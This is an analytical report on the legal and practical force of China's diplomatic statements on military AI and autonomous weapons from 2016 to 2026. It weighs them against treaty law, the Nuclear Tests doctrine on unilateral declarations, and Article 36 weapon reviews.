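# What China's diplomatic positions on military AI commit it to

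## What counts as a commitment, and what has China said?

Since 2016 China has set out its views on military artificial intelligence (AI) in position papers, negotiating proposals and a government white paper. It has endorsed one international summit text on the subject and declined to endorse two others, and its leader, Xi Jinping, has reached understandings with two American presidents. Most of this diplomacy concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much of it also concerns human control, meaning people's ability to decide on, supervise and stop a weapon's use of force. States disagree on how much human control a weapon needs.

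It is hard to tell whether any of these texts obliges China to do anything, because people tend to confuse three things: the wording of a text, the rules that legally bind China, and the conduct of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A government can publish strong language that creates no duty, have a duty that its forces ignore, or follow a practice that it never promised to anyone.

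### Where the texts come from

Several of the papers belong to talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties negotiate separate protocols on particular weapons. Ziegler (2026) counts 128 parties in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Since 2017, a CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most parties wanted to negotiate a binding protocol in November 2026, but the word "negotiate" was dropped because Russia would not accept it. Consensus also lets a state speak up for a treaty while expecting another state to block it.

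Governments held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding text that states could choose to endorse, and no single government could veto it for the rest.

Meetings between leaders often produce no joint document. Each government may publish a readout, its own summary of the meeting, which the other side need not have agreed to. Officials also talk to the press. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report the latest understanding in the words of the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This is one side's account rather than a text that both sides have approved.

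### The kinds of statement a state can make

Nuclear diplomacy offers clear examples, because China has made promises and proposals about nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964.

A treaty binds a state that has consented to it, normally by ratifying it. China has ratified a protocol to the treaty that keeps Latin America and the Caribbean free of nuclear weapons (State Council Information Office of China, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, 2025). The protocol legally obliges China not to use nuclear weapons against the region's states.

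A unilateral declaration is a public statement by one state. In its *Statement on security assurances* (1995), China made much the same promise to every non-nuclear state, this time without a treaty. Such a declaration can be legally binding, but only under conditions that many official statements do not meet.

A political commitment is a promise between states that is not legally binding but has diplomatic consequences if broken. In June 1998, for example, China and the United States declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. If either had broken that promise, the other could have protested, published what it knew and trusted its partner less, but it would have had no legal claim.

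The remaining two kinds of statement are easy to mistake for commitments. One is a call for other states to act. In its 1995 statement, China wrote that all nuclear-weapon states "should undertake not to be the first to use nuclear weapons". Such a call leaves every government, including China's, free to wait for the others. The other is a proposal for a future rule. China sent a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use to the other four recognised nuclear powers in January 1994, and raised the idea again in a working paper, *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). A proposal creates no rule until other states accept it, so the state that made it may lawfully keep doing what the rule would forbid, unless another obligation prohibits it. This is important for autonomous weapons because a state can favour a ban and still build the weapons until one is agreed.

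A single document can contain a declaration, a call and a proposal, as the 1995 statement does in about a page. The verbs are the best guide to which is which. China "undertakes" not to use nuclear weapons first, says that nuclear-weapon states "should undertake" the same, and "strongly calls for" a convention. Only the first of these is about China's own conduct.

### When a public statement binds in law

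The leading case is *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, decided in 1974 by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states. Australia and New Zealand had each sued France in 1973 to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear.

While the cases were pending, the French president's office declared on 8 June 1974 that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. Over the next four months the president, the foreign minister and the defence minister repeated the point in a letter, at press conferences, on television and before the UN General Assembly. Australia's Attorney-General argued that the June communiqué was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking", and in September he told the Australian Senate that the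 foreign minister's words also fell far short of one, as the International Court of Justice recorded in its judgment. In his view, France was announcing that it would test underground without promising never to test in the air again.

The Court disagreed. It held that France had assumed an obligation to conduct no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, so the two claimants already had what they sought and nothing remained to decide. The vote in *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* was nine to six.

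The Court reasoned that a state's public declaration binds it if the state means to be bound. Nobody has to give anything in return, accept the promise or even reply to it, and the declaration can be spoken or written. It binds because of good faith, so other states may rely on the promise and insist that the state keep it. France was bound to stop testing even though it had never conceded that any rule of law required it to, and it could not change its mind arbitrarily. But the Court added that when a state limits its own freedom of action, others must read its words narrowly, a caution that bears on every text China has issued about AI.

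The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts that works to codify international law, later drew on this judgment and other practice to write ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. The principles are guidance and have no treaty force of their own, but several of them help in interpreting the Chinese texts.

A statement can bind a state only if the speaker has the authority to commit it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office. Other representatives have it only if the state has authorised them, and only within their own field. Xi Jinping could therefore bind China by a public statement, but a diplomat who submits a working paper in Geneva would need authorisation to do so.

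To count as a commitment, a promise must be worded in "clear and specific" terms, and if its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. A promise to stop atmospheric tests in a named ocean easily meets this standard, but a promise to act prudently or responsibly would be unlikely to, since no judge could say where the duty began.

Several statements can add up to one commitment. The Court treated the French declarations as a whole, and the Commission noted that each one alone might not have bound France. China's repeated statements can count in the same way if they repeat a promise, but repeating a call on other states does not turn it into a promise by China.

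Other governments' reactions help to show what a statement meant and whether anyone took it for a promise. In the Court's view, however, a declaration can bind a state even if no other government replies. A state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Relevant factors include any withdrawal terms in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

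Even after the Nuclear Tests judgments, not every official statement is legally binding. In two 1986 judgments, Nicaragua v. United States and Burkina Faso/Mali, the Court examined government declarations and found no sign that the governments had meant to take on a legal duty. "It all depends on the intention of the State in question," it wrote in the second.

### Five questions to put to a text

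The law on declarations settles whether a statement has legal force. It does not settle whether the statement asks anything much of the state that made it. For that, five questions are more useful:

1. **Whom does it bind?** A sentence may speak for China, for a group of states that includes China, or for "all countries".
2. **What must they do or not do?** "Will not test in the atmosphere" names an abstention. "Will exercise restraint" leaves the speaker to decide what counts.
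3. **Under what conditions?** A promise may depend on other states' consent, on a definition that nobody has yet agreed, or on the speaker's own view of its security.
4. **Can others check?** Satellites, inspectors, seismic stations or published records may show what happened. Sometimes nothing does.
5. **What follows from a breach?** The answer may be a legal claim, a diplomatic cost, or no consequence at all.

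A statement is a concrete obligation if it binds China itself, specifies what China must do or not do, and lets outsiders judge whether China has complied. The definition doesn't require legal force because a text can be legally binding without being concrete, and vice versa.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally binding on China. Its sixth article obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date or number of warheads, so a government can claim to be complying for decades while its arsenal grows. China's moratorium on nuclear tests has weaker legal backing but is more specific. China signed the treaty that bans such tests in 1996, but the treaty has not entered into force, and until it does, a signatory is only obliged not to defeat its purpose. The moratorium rules out a specific act, though, and a worldwide network of monitoring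 stations, some of them in China, can detect all but very small explosions. Outsiders can therefore judge whether China has kept the moratorium much more easily than whether it has negotiated in good faith.

### A worked example: no first use of nuclear weapons

China's best-known military promise is its pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* connects the language of China's later disarmament proposals to a statement from October 1964, the month of China's first nuclear test. In the 1995 wording, China "undertakes" never to use nuclear weapons first, whatever the situation.

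The pledge binds only China, and what it rules out needs little interpretation. It is also unconditional, which is unusual. When the five nuclear powers gave assurances to non-nuclear states in April 1995, China made no exceptions, while some of the others kept them, for instance for an attack by a state allied with another nuclear power.

China's no-first-use pledge is hard to verify. Before a strike there is little to inspect, because the pledge covers the use of nuclear weapons but not their number, their readiness or the plans for them. A strike itself would be obvious, but governments might dispute who had fired first. The 2025 white paper restated the pledge and, a few paragraphs later, listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports a US intelligence allegation that China has put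 intercontinental missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. These steps are consistent with the pledge, since a country that intends to strike only second has good reason to want missiles that can survive a first strike or launch before it lands. But the same missiles could also be used to strike first. The pledge's wording also doesn't settle whether a launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded, would count as first use.

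Outsiders have so little to inspect that they study the texts. When a Chinese proposal on reforming the global order left out the no-first-use pledge, *China's No First Use of Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, asked whether the policy was changing. The white paper's restatement of the pledge is good evidence that the declared policy has not changed, but it cannot show what Chinese commanders would do in a war.

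The evidence is mixed on whether China's no-first-use pledge is legally binding. China used the word "undertakes", addressed the statement to the world, had it circulated as a UN document and has repeated the pledge ever since, which is a strong record under the Guiding Principles. But in a 2005 report to the International Law Commission, the special rapporteur concluded that the nuclear powers' statements of April 1995 seemed to be mainly political. That conclusion fits China less well than the others. The rapporteur was examining the assurances to non-nuclear states, which appear alongside the no-first-use clause in the Chinese text, and relied partly on the nuclear powers' arguments to the International Court of Justice that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. The report cites Britain, the United States, Russia and France for those arguments, not China. No court has ruled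 on the question, but there is at least a respectable case that the pledge binds China in law.

Whether the no-first-use pledge is legally binding would matter little after a breach. China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and a state that had just suffered a nuclear attack would be focused on retaliation rather than legal action. In peacetime, China upholds the pledge because it has staked its reputation on it for sixty years.

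The pledge only just counts as a concrete obligation, since outsiders could recognise a breach, but only after it had happened. Breaches of promises about human control of weapons are harder to detect. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but even after a strike, outsiders may not be able to tell whether an officer or software chose it.

### The documents, 2016 to November 2026

| Date | Document or statement | Who speaks |
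|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Position paper on autonomous weapons for the CCW | China |
| 2018 | Position paper on autonomous weapons for the GGE | China |
| 2021 | Position paper on regulating military uses of AI | China |
| 2022 | Working paper on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons for the GGE | China |
| 2023 | REAIM summit text, The Hague | Endorsing states, including China |
| 2024 | REAIM summit text, Seoul | Endorsing states, without China |
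| November 2024 | Understanding on human control of nuclear weapons | Xi and Joe Biden |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control, with a chapter on emerging fields such as AI | China |
| 2026 | REAIM summit text, A Coruña | Endorsing states, without China |
| November 2026 | Understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions | Xi and Donald Trump, as Bessent described it |
| November 2026 | Final report of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference | CCW parties, by consensus |

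## What already binds China, whatever it says about AI?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon an army uses, including kinds its drafters never imagined. China therefore had legal duties regarding AI weapons before it published its first paper on them in 2016, and would still have them if it withdrew every paper since.

### The treaties China has joined

In 1956, China ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which mainly protect people who have fallen into enemy hands or can no longer fight, such as prisoners and the wounded. The rules on choosing targets and reviewing new weapons are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which deals with wars between states. China acceded to it on 14 September 1983, together with Protocol II on civil wars. It was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to do so, according to *Accession to the Protocols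 by the People's Republic of China*, a notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

China joined Protocol I with one reservation, on extradition, and accepted all its rules on targets and weapons as written. The United States has never ratified the protocol and recognises many of its rules only as customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as binding. On paper, China has therefore committed to more than its main rival.

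China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, so it might argue that a war there was a civil war, to which Protocol I does not apply. The core rules on targeting would still bind the PLA, because they are also customary law in civil wars.

China belongs to the CCW and all five of its protocols, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out in the 2025 white paper. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. None was written with AI in mind, but the rules on mines are relevant because a mine explodes when it senses a person or a vehicle, without anyone deciding on that particular explosion. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore treats such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The amended mines protocol requires measures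 such as fencing and monitoring to protect civilians, and it limits how long some mines may stay active. On the ICRC's definition, China already accepts detailed limits on one simple kind of autonomous weapon, though it has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

### What the rules ask of a commander

A commander using an autonomous weapon picks an area, a period and a "target profile", the pattern of shape, heat, speed or radar signature that will trigger a strike, rather than a particular target and moment as with an ordinary weapon. The commander doesn't know which object will match the profile, or when. But the law places its duties on people, so the commander cannot leave the legal judgement to the software. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates the weapon must first assess every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active.

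Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy brigade from reaching a river crossing and has twenty loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until their software finds something that matches a target profile, then dive onto it. The profile here describes one model of armoured troop carrier. The commander plans to let the munitions search forty square kilometres of farmland, with a small town in the middle, for three hours.

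**Distinction** requires the commander to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An armoured troop carrier is a military objective by its nature, and it will almost certainly still be one in three hours. The commander must also know what else could match the target profile. If civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger a strike, launching the munitions is an indiscriminate attack. In the ICRC's view, launching them without knowing whether this could happen is also indiscriminate.

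Suppose the enemy also moves infantry in ordinary utility trucks, and the commander wants to add those to the profile. A truck is a military objective only while the enemy uses it for military purposes, and families fleeing the town may be driving the same model. A profile for people would be worse still, because the law protects a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender, and to a sensor that soldier can look much like one about to raise a rifle to fire.

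**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the commander should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A carrier on a farm track and one parked outside the town's clinic match the profile equally well. Destroying the first might harm no civilians, while destroying the second might kill patients and leave the town without medical care. The commander has to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of that care. The military advantage can also change during the operation. If the brigade turns back after an hour, destroying a few stragglers gains little. Since the commander cannot weigh each strike as it happens, the only safe course is to narrow the operation until every strike it allows would pass the test. That might mean leaving the town out of the search area and limiting the attack to six munitions and forty minutes.

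**Precaution** requires constant care to spare civilians. A commander must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a remotely piloted drone is available and its operator could look at each target before firing, the commander may have to use it instead of an autonomous weapon. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. Once autonomous munitions are in the air, someone needs to be able to watch what is happening and stop them.

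None of the figures in this example comes from a treaty. The law sets standards and leaves the commander to apply them, which makes a breach hard to prove from outside. Investigators might find a burnt-out truck and dead civilians, but the attack's legality depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected at launch, and most of the evidence for that would be in the PLA's own files.

The ICRC's interpretation carries weight but doesn't bind states, and they disagree about when an "attack" begins, a point on which much of the interpretation depends. The ICRC says an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because no human assesses anything after that. Some governments may hold that it begins only when the weapon selects a target.

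### The duty to review new weapons

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had little occasion to apply the rules on targeting. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies in peacetime. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Each state reviews its own weapons. In countries that describe their procedures, military or defence ministry lawyers usually do the review, with advice from engineers and doctors. The Protocol doesn't prescribe a method, create an international reviewer or require a government to publish the result. States would have been very unlikely to agree to publication, because a useful review describes what a secret weapon can do and where it fails.

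Learning systems make this procedure harder, because a reviewer has to judge what a weapon will do in its normal or expected use. A few trials of a rifle settle that question for decades. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its training data, and its developers may be unable to explain why it classed one vehicle as a tank and another as a bus. If it keeps learning after deployment, it is no longer exactly the weapon the lawyers approved. Swarms are also difficult to review, because many units reacting to one another can behave in ways that no single unit shows in testing, so the reviewer can only estimate how a swarm will probably behave.

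Ordinary software updates raise the same problem. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. In wartime, engineers might change the recognition software every few days, faster than any legal office could test it. The ICRC also argues that a weapon should fail the review if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because they then cannot direct it at a military objective.

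Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that Article 36 binds China but that Beijing reveals very little about how it carries out its reviews. He adds that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building. Outside checks are weak. Mako lists the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court, of which China is not a member. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese reviewers have approved, restricted or rejected a particular AI weapon, or whether they have examined it at all. Article 36 therefore legally binds China to a definite act, but it falls short of a concrete obligation because outsiders cannot verify compliance.

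In December 2016, shortly before the GGE began its work, China told the other CCW parties that such national reviews have a positive role but cannot resolve the concerns about lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) gives two reasons: reviews differ from state to state, and their findings have no binding legal force.

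The first reason is sound, because two governments can examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions, and neither has to tell the other. The second is only partly right, because although one state's finding does not bind another, China is legally bound to carry out the review and to obey any prohibition it identifies. If Chinese lawyers found that a weapon could never be used lawfully, the PLA could not lawfully use it, whatever the status of their report.

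In the same 2016 paper, China doubted that lethal autonomous weapons could distinguish between civilians and combatants, and said they were incapable of proportionate decisions. Some of these weapons could still be lawful, because a commander can make the proportionality judgement before launch, as in the river-crossing example. But a Chinese reviewer who shared the paper's view would have to limit their use to places and targets where the software would not have to make such judgements.

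### Does "must comply with humanitarian law" add anything?

Chinese texts on military AI repeatedly call for it to comply with humanitarian law. In 2016 China wrote that this law should "in principle" govern lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 white paper, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is firmer, saying that military uses of AI "must" accord with humanitarian law and other applicable international law. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW parties the same month, also calls for AI to comply with that law and adds that states should "strive to minimize collateral casualties".

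There is a strong case that the formula adds nothing. As the ICRC explains, the law already applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI. The CCW parties, including China, reaffirmed in 2019 that it covers autonomous weapons. A promise to obey it therefore creates no new duty. The formula also doesn't specify which weapons or uses China thinks the law rules out, so it gives outsiders nothing new to check.

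The addition about casualties is, if anything, weaker than the law. Protocol I requires "all feasible precautions" to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians and damage to their homes and other property. "Strive to minimize" could describe much less effort. The working paper cannot reduce China's treaty obligations, but anyone who took its wording as the standard would expect too little of China.

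Governments do not always accept that existing law covers a new technology, as the debate over cyber operations shows. The ICRC maintains that humanitarian law already governs military cyber operations during armed conflict, according to *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, a report from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. China has been reluctant to say so. The white paper chapter that requires military AI to follow humanitarian law also describes China's approach to applying the law of armed conflict in cyberspace as "prudent" and encourages states to negotiate new instruments. Hesitant governments have argued that rules for fighting in cyberspace would make such fighting seem legitimate. Supporters of applying the law answer that the rules of war have never made war lawful, and that without them hospitals and power stations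 would lose protection.

The cyber passage shows that China could have chosen not to make its statement on AI. Now that it has, Chinese lawyers would find it awkward to argue that AI weapons are too new for the existing rules, and other governments can quote China's words back to it. The shift from "in principle" to "must" makes the statement harder to get around. This is a real but small gain, because the statement adds no new duty.

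The two passages can also cover the same operation, since the ICRC counts cyber operations among the military uses of AI. If the PLA used an AI system in a cyberattack on an enemy's electricity grid, the passage on AI would require it to follow humanitarian law, but the passage on cyberspace would leave it unclear how China thinks that law applies.

### What the Red Cross wants to add

China wrote of a "legal gap" in its 2016 paper, and the ICRC agrees that there is one, believing that existing law restricts autonomous weapons severely but "does not hold all the answers". The ICRC also says that its proposals are grounded in existing principles and that a rigorous Article 36 review should already produce many of them, which seems to weaken its argument. A government content with current law could reply that states need better reviews rather than a new treaty.

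The ICRC answers that states read the existing rules differently, so one state can review a weapon carefully and still permit what another forbids. A treaty would settle on one reading. The ICRC also wants some rules that go beyond present law. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. For the rest, it would limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene.

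The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how an agreed text could fall short of this. The ICRC supported the GGE's draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it didn't ban weapons that target people and no longer included a clause limiting autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed wording for both, partly so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law.

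Either clause would give China a new duty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. But no treaty in force for China expressly bans the PLA from building such a weapon, and the review that might stop it would be private.

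## What does the 2021 position paper oblige China to do?

On 13 December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented a short paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. China had already submitted papers on autonomous weapons in 2016 and 2018, but this one covered all military uses of AI. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Li called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English text the next day as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021).

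Unlike France's declarations on atmospheric nuclear tests, the paper contains no promise about its author's own weapons.

### The eight headings

The paper opens with the risks of military AI. Its main part begins "China calls for the following", and eight paragraphs follow, each on one subject.

| Heading | Who should act | Verb | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Countries, "especially major countries" | need to | Develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly; refrain from seeking absolute military advantage; prevent miscalculation and escalation |
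| Military policies | Countries | need to bear in mind | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| | China ("we") | oppose | Moves to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security by using an advantage in AI |
| Law and ethics | Countries | need to | Observe national or regional ethical norms; ensure that new weapons comply with humanitarian law; strive to reduce casualties and damage; prevent misuse |
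| Technological security | Countries | need to | Keep making AI more secure, reliable and manageable |
| | Nobody named | must | Keep relevant weapon systems under human control; make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time; guarantee data security |
| | Nobody named | should | Restrict the military use of AI data |
| Research and development | Countries | need to | Enhance self-restraint; build in necessary human-machine interaction; hold people finally responsible; train operators |
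| Risk management | Countries | need to, should | Regulate military AI, in particular by tier and category; avoid premature use of dangerous technologies; study risks; limit proliferation |
| Rule-making | Countries | need to | Hold dialogues and work towards a universal international regime |
| International cooperation | Developed countries | should | Help developing countries to govern AI |
| | "We" | need to | Oppose ideological lines and overstretched ideas of national security; remove barriers in science and technology |

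"Countries" and "major countries" both include China, and a government that tells everyone else to keep weapons under human control can hardly claim to be exempt. This is the best argument for treating the paper as a commitment. But China did not say that it would follow these rules before other states did, or regardless of whether they did. It did say so about nuclear weapons, when it undertook not to use them first under any circumstances. The 2021 paper does not use the word "undertakes". Where China speaks only for itself, it "welcomes", "calls for" or "opposes", and it opposes only other governments' behaviour.

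China's later descriptions of the paper support this reading. In a working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) wrote that it had "put forward proposals" and would welcome feedback. In its November 2025 working paper for the CCW parties, China wrote that it had faithfully fulfilled its "obligations" under the Convention, but called its AI papers "proposals". Since a declaration binds a state only if the state means to be bound, this distinction is strong evidence that the 2021 paper created no legal duty.

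The paper is also not a political commitment, because China promised nothing to anyone. If the PLA ignored it, other governments could accuse China of hypocrisy but not of breaking a promise.

### Are the Chinese verbs any stronger?

The duties appear to be worded as "should" in Chinese too, so translators may not have softened them. Huanqiu's Chinese news report *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021) summarises Li's presentation of the paper, using the verb *ying* (应, "should") in several clauses. For example, countries *ying* exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, and military AI *bu ying* ("should not") become a tool for starting wars.

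*Ying* usually means "should", but in a treaty it can also mean "shall", as it does in the Chinese text of the UN Charter. The verb alone therefore does not determine whether a duty is binding. That depends on whether states have agreed to the sentence, and Li was presenting what one state urged the others to do.

The summary's clause on human control uses a different verb, *yao* (要), which can mean "must", "should" or "need to". The same verb introduces the call to keep improving the reliability of AI, so nothing in the Chinese wording makes human control a stricter duty than improving reliability.

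The Chinese and English texts of later documents also suggest that an English "must" means little. The English version of the 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* says that "we must" develop AI for good and that countries "should" be prudent about military AI. The Chinese version uses *ying* for "must" and *yinggai*, a longer form of the same word, for "should". China's 2025 submission to the UN says in English that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". The Chinese text has no word for "must" there, only a phrase about ensuring that people control the weapons.

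### Human control of "relevant" weapons

In the paper's strongest clause, China states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people can suspend them. China does not say whether governments, commanders or manufacturers are responsible for this.

The 2021 position paper also does not define which weapon systems are "relevant." The term could include or exclude a warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, or army software that recommends targets but leaves the firing to a gun crew. A government accused of ignoring the clause could answer that it never covered the weapon in question.

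The position paper is equally unclear about how much control humans must have. The officer who switches on the ship's gun has some control over it, but far less than one who approves every shot. Li's Chinese summary is broader, since it covers "AI weapons" without the word "relevant" and says that they must stay under human control forever, but it doesn't define control either.

The clause on suspension comes closest to a concrete obligation, because an engineer with access to a weapon could test whether its crew can stop it after launch. But the clause requires only efforts to keep weapons stoppable. If jamming cut the radio link to a loitering munition and it kept searching, its makers could still say they had tried. Foreign engineers also would not normally have access to a Chinese munition.

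### Three clauses put to the test

**Refraining from "absolute military advantage".** Almost no conduct would clearly breach this clause. Even if a country's AI is far better than its rivals', its advantage is only relative while they can still do it serious harm. The clause also concerns what a country seeks, so outsiders would need evidence of its aims as well as its weapons. An official Chinese plan to make the PLA unbeatable through AI would be a breach, but a large fleet of autonomous drones would not, because China could call it defensive. Treaties that limit military advantage usually set numerical limits, such as a ceiling on warheads, but this clause sets none.

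China seems to have had the United States in mind, and to see the clause as describing American conduct. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office accused "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Mokry (2025) concludes from the context that this can only mean the United States.

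The 2021 position paper calls for "self-restraint" in research, but no observable conduct would count as a breach. The paper names no project that a country should give up and no level of spending from which to measure restraint. A government could double its research budget and still claim restraint by saying that it had considered a larger increase. Because the restraint is "self-restraint", each country also sets its own limit and decides whether it has kept to it.

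China could have been more specific. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu, 2021), a Tsinghua University article published the day after Li's speech, describes several schemes that scholars had devised for controlling AI weapons. Most would ban machines that can evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, and would keep AI out of nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts had discussed such schemes at Tsinghua on 4 December, nine days before China submitted its paper. A promise not to build either kind of system would have made clear what China had to refrain from doing, though outsiders would still have struggled to check whether it complied.

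The clause on **tiered regulation** has more content, because it describes something a government can do or fail to do. Under it, a government would sort military AI into classes and apply stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. A country with no such rules, or with the same rules for a logistics program and an armed drone, would not be following it.

But the clause leaves open how many tiers there should be, what belongs in the highest and whether anything in it should be forbidden. A country could comply in full by putting all its armed drones in a top tier and requiring one extra signature for each, and it could keep these rules secret. The clause would become a concrete obligation only if China said that it applies to the PLA and published at least an outline of the tiers.

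Several other clauses let each country set its own standard. A country should observe "national or regional" ethical norms, and those norms may be its own. It should provide whatever human-machine interaction is "necessary", given the combat environment and the weapon. An army that thought human approval too slow for a particular battle could decide that very little interaction was necessary.

### What China asks of others

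The last paragraph of the paper is mainly about other governments. In it, China calls on developed countries to help developing ones, and it counts itself as a developing country. It also calls on countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and to stop defining national security too broadly.

China often makes these complaints about American restrictions on technology. Zhu's article gives examples from the time, including US government bans on drones from the Chinese company DJI and a plan to add AI technologies to the American export control list. Industry objected to the plan, and in September 2021 a US Commerce Department official refused in Congress to produce the overdue list.

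It would be easier to tell whether another country had ignored the clause on barriers than whether China had ignored the one on human control, because governments usually publish their export bans. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether a ban is justified, partly because the paper also asks countries, under risk management, to limit the proliferation of military AI. An exporter that refused to sell advanced chips to a foreign army would be doing that, while also putting up one of the barriers that China wants removed.

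China would also not accept that the clause on sovereignty covers an AI-enabled attack on Taiwan. The clause opposes the use of AI to undermine the sovereignty of "other countries", and China does not regard Taiwan as another country.

### How others received the paper

Chinese officials and state media presented the paper as an attempt to build international norms. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said it aimed to promote the idea of AI that is "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). A China Daily editorial, *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), described it as part of China's effort to lead international security governance. Zhu suggested that Chinese and American officials exchange and explain their documents on military AI, including this paper and the Pentagon's ethical principles. This would be useful even if none of the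 documents were binding, because each side could learn how the other used terms such as human control.

India's Takshashila Institution concluded in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible international player. It read the position paper as saying that countries should debate and "perhaps" give up weaponising AI. Ellis (2026), in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis on Chinese political language about autonomous weapons, cites earlier research that found China urging regulation abroad while developing such weapons at home.

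Both views can be right, because a government can want rules and also want credit for proposing them. China has repeated the paper's main points for years, which suggests that the paper was more than a one-off publicity exercise. But the paper restricted no Chinese programme, so China gave up very little by promoting it. A better test of China's intentions is how it responds when other states propose rules that would bind it.

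Some readers read the paper as more binding than it was. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, headlined its summary *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), though China had announced no regulation of its own forces. The summary also used "shall" in describing how countries should refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, where the official English version uses "need to".

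### Did later statements become firmer?

China has restated its general position many times since 2021. The clause on human control is the easiest to trace across the documents.

| Date | Document | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | Nobody named | Keep relevant weapon systems under human control and make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them |
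| November 2022 | Position paper on AI ethics | Governments | Require developers to keep AI under human control at all times |
| October 2023 | *Global AI Governance Initiative* | AI developers | Keep AI under human control at all times |
| April 2025 | Submission to the UN Secretary-General | Nobody named | Ensure that relevant weapon systems are under human control |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | Nobody named | Ensure that all relevant weapon systems are under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions |
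| June 2026 | Speech at the UN | The international community | Keep all relevant weapon systems under human control at all times |

The later wording is more emphatic, adding "all" and "at all times". But the general policy documents that followed omit the call for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which was the part of the 2021 clause that was easiest to verify. China returned to the question of stopping a weapon only in its separate papers on autonomous weapons.

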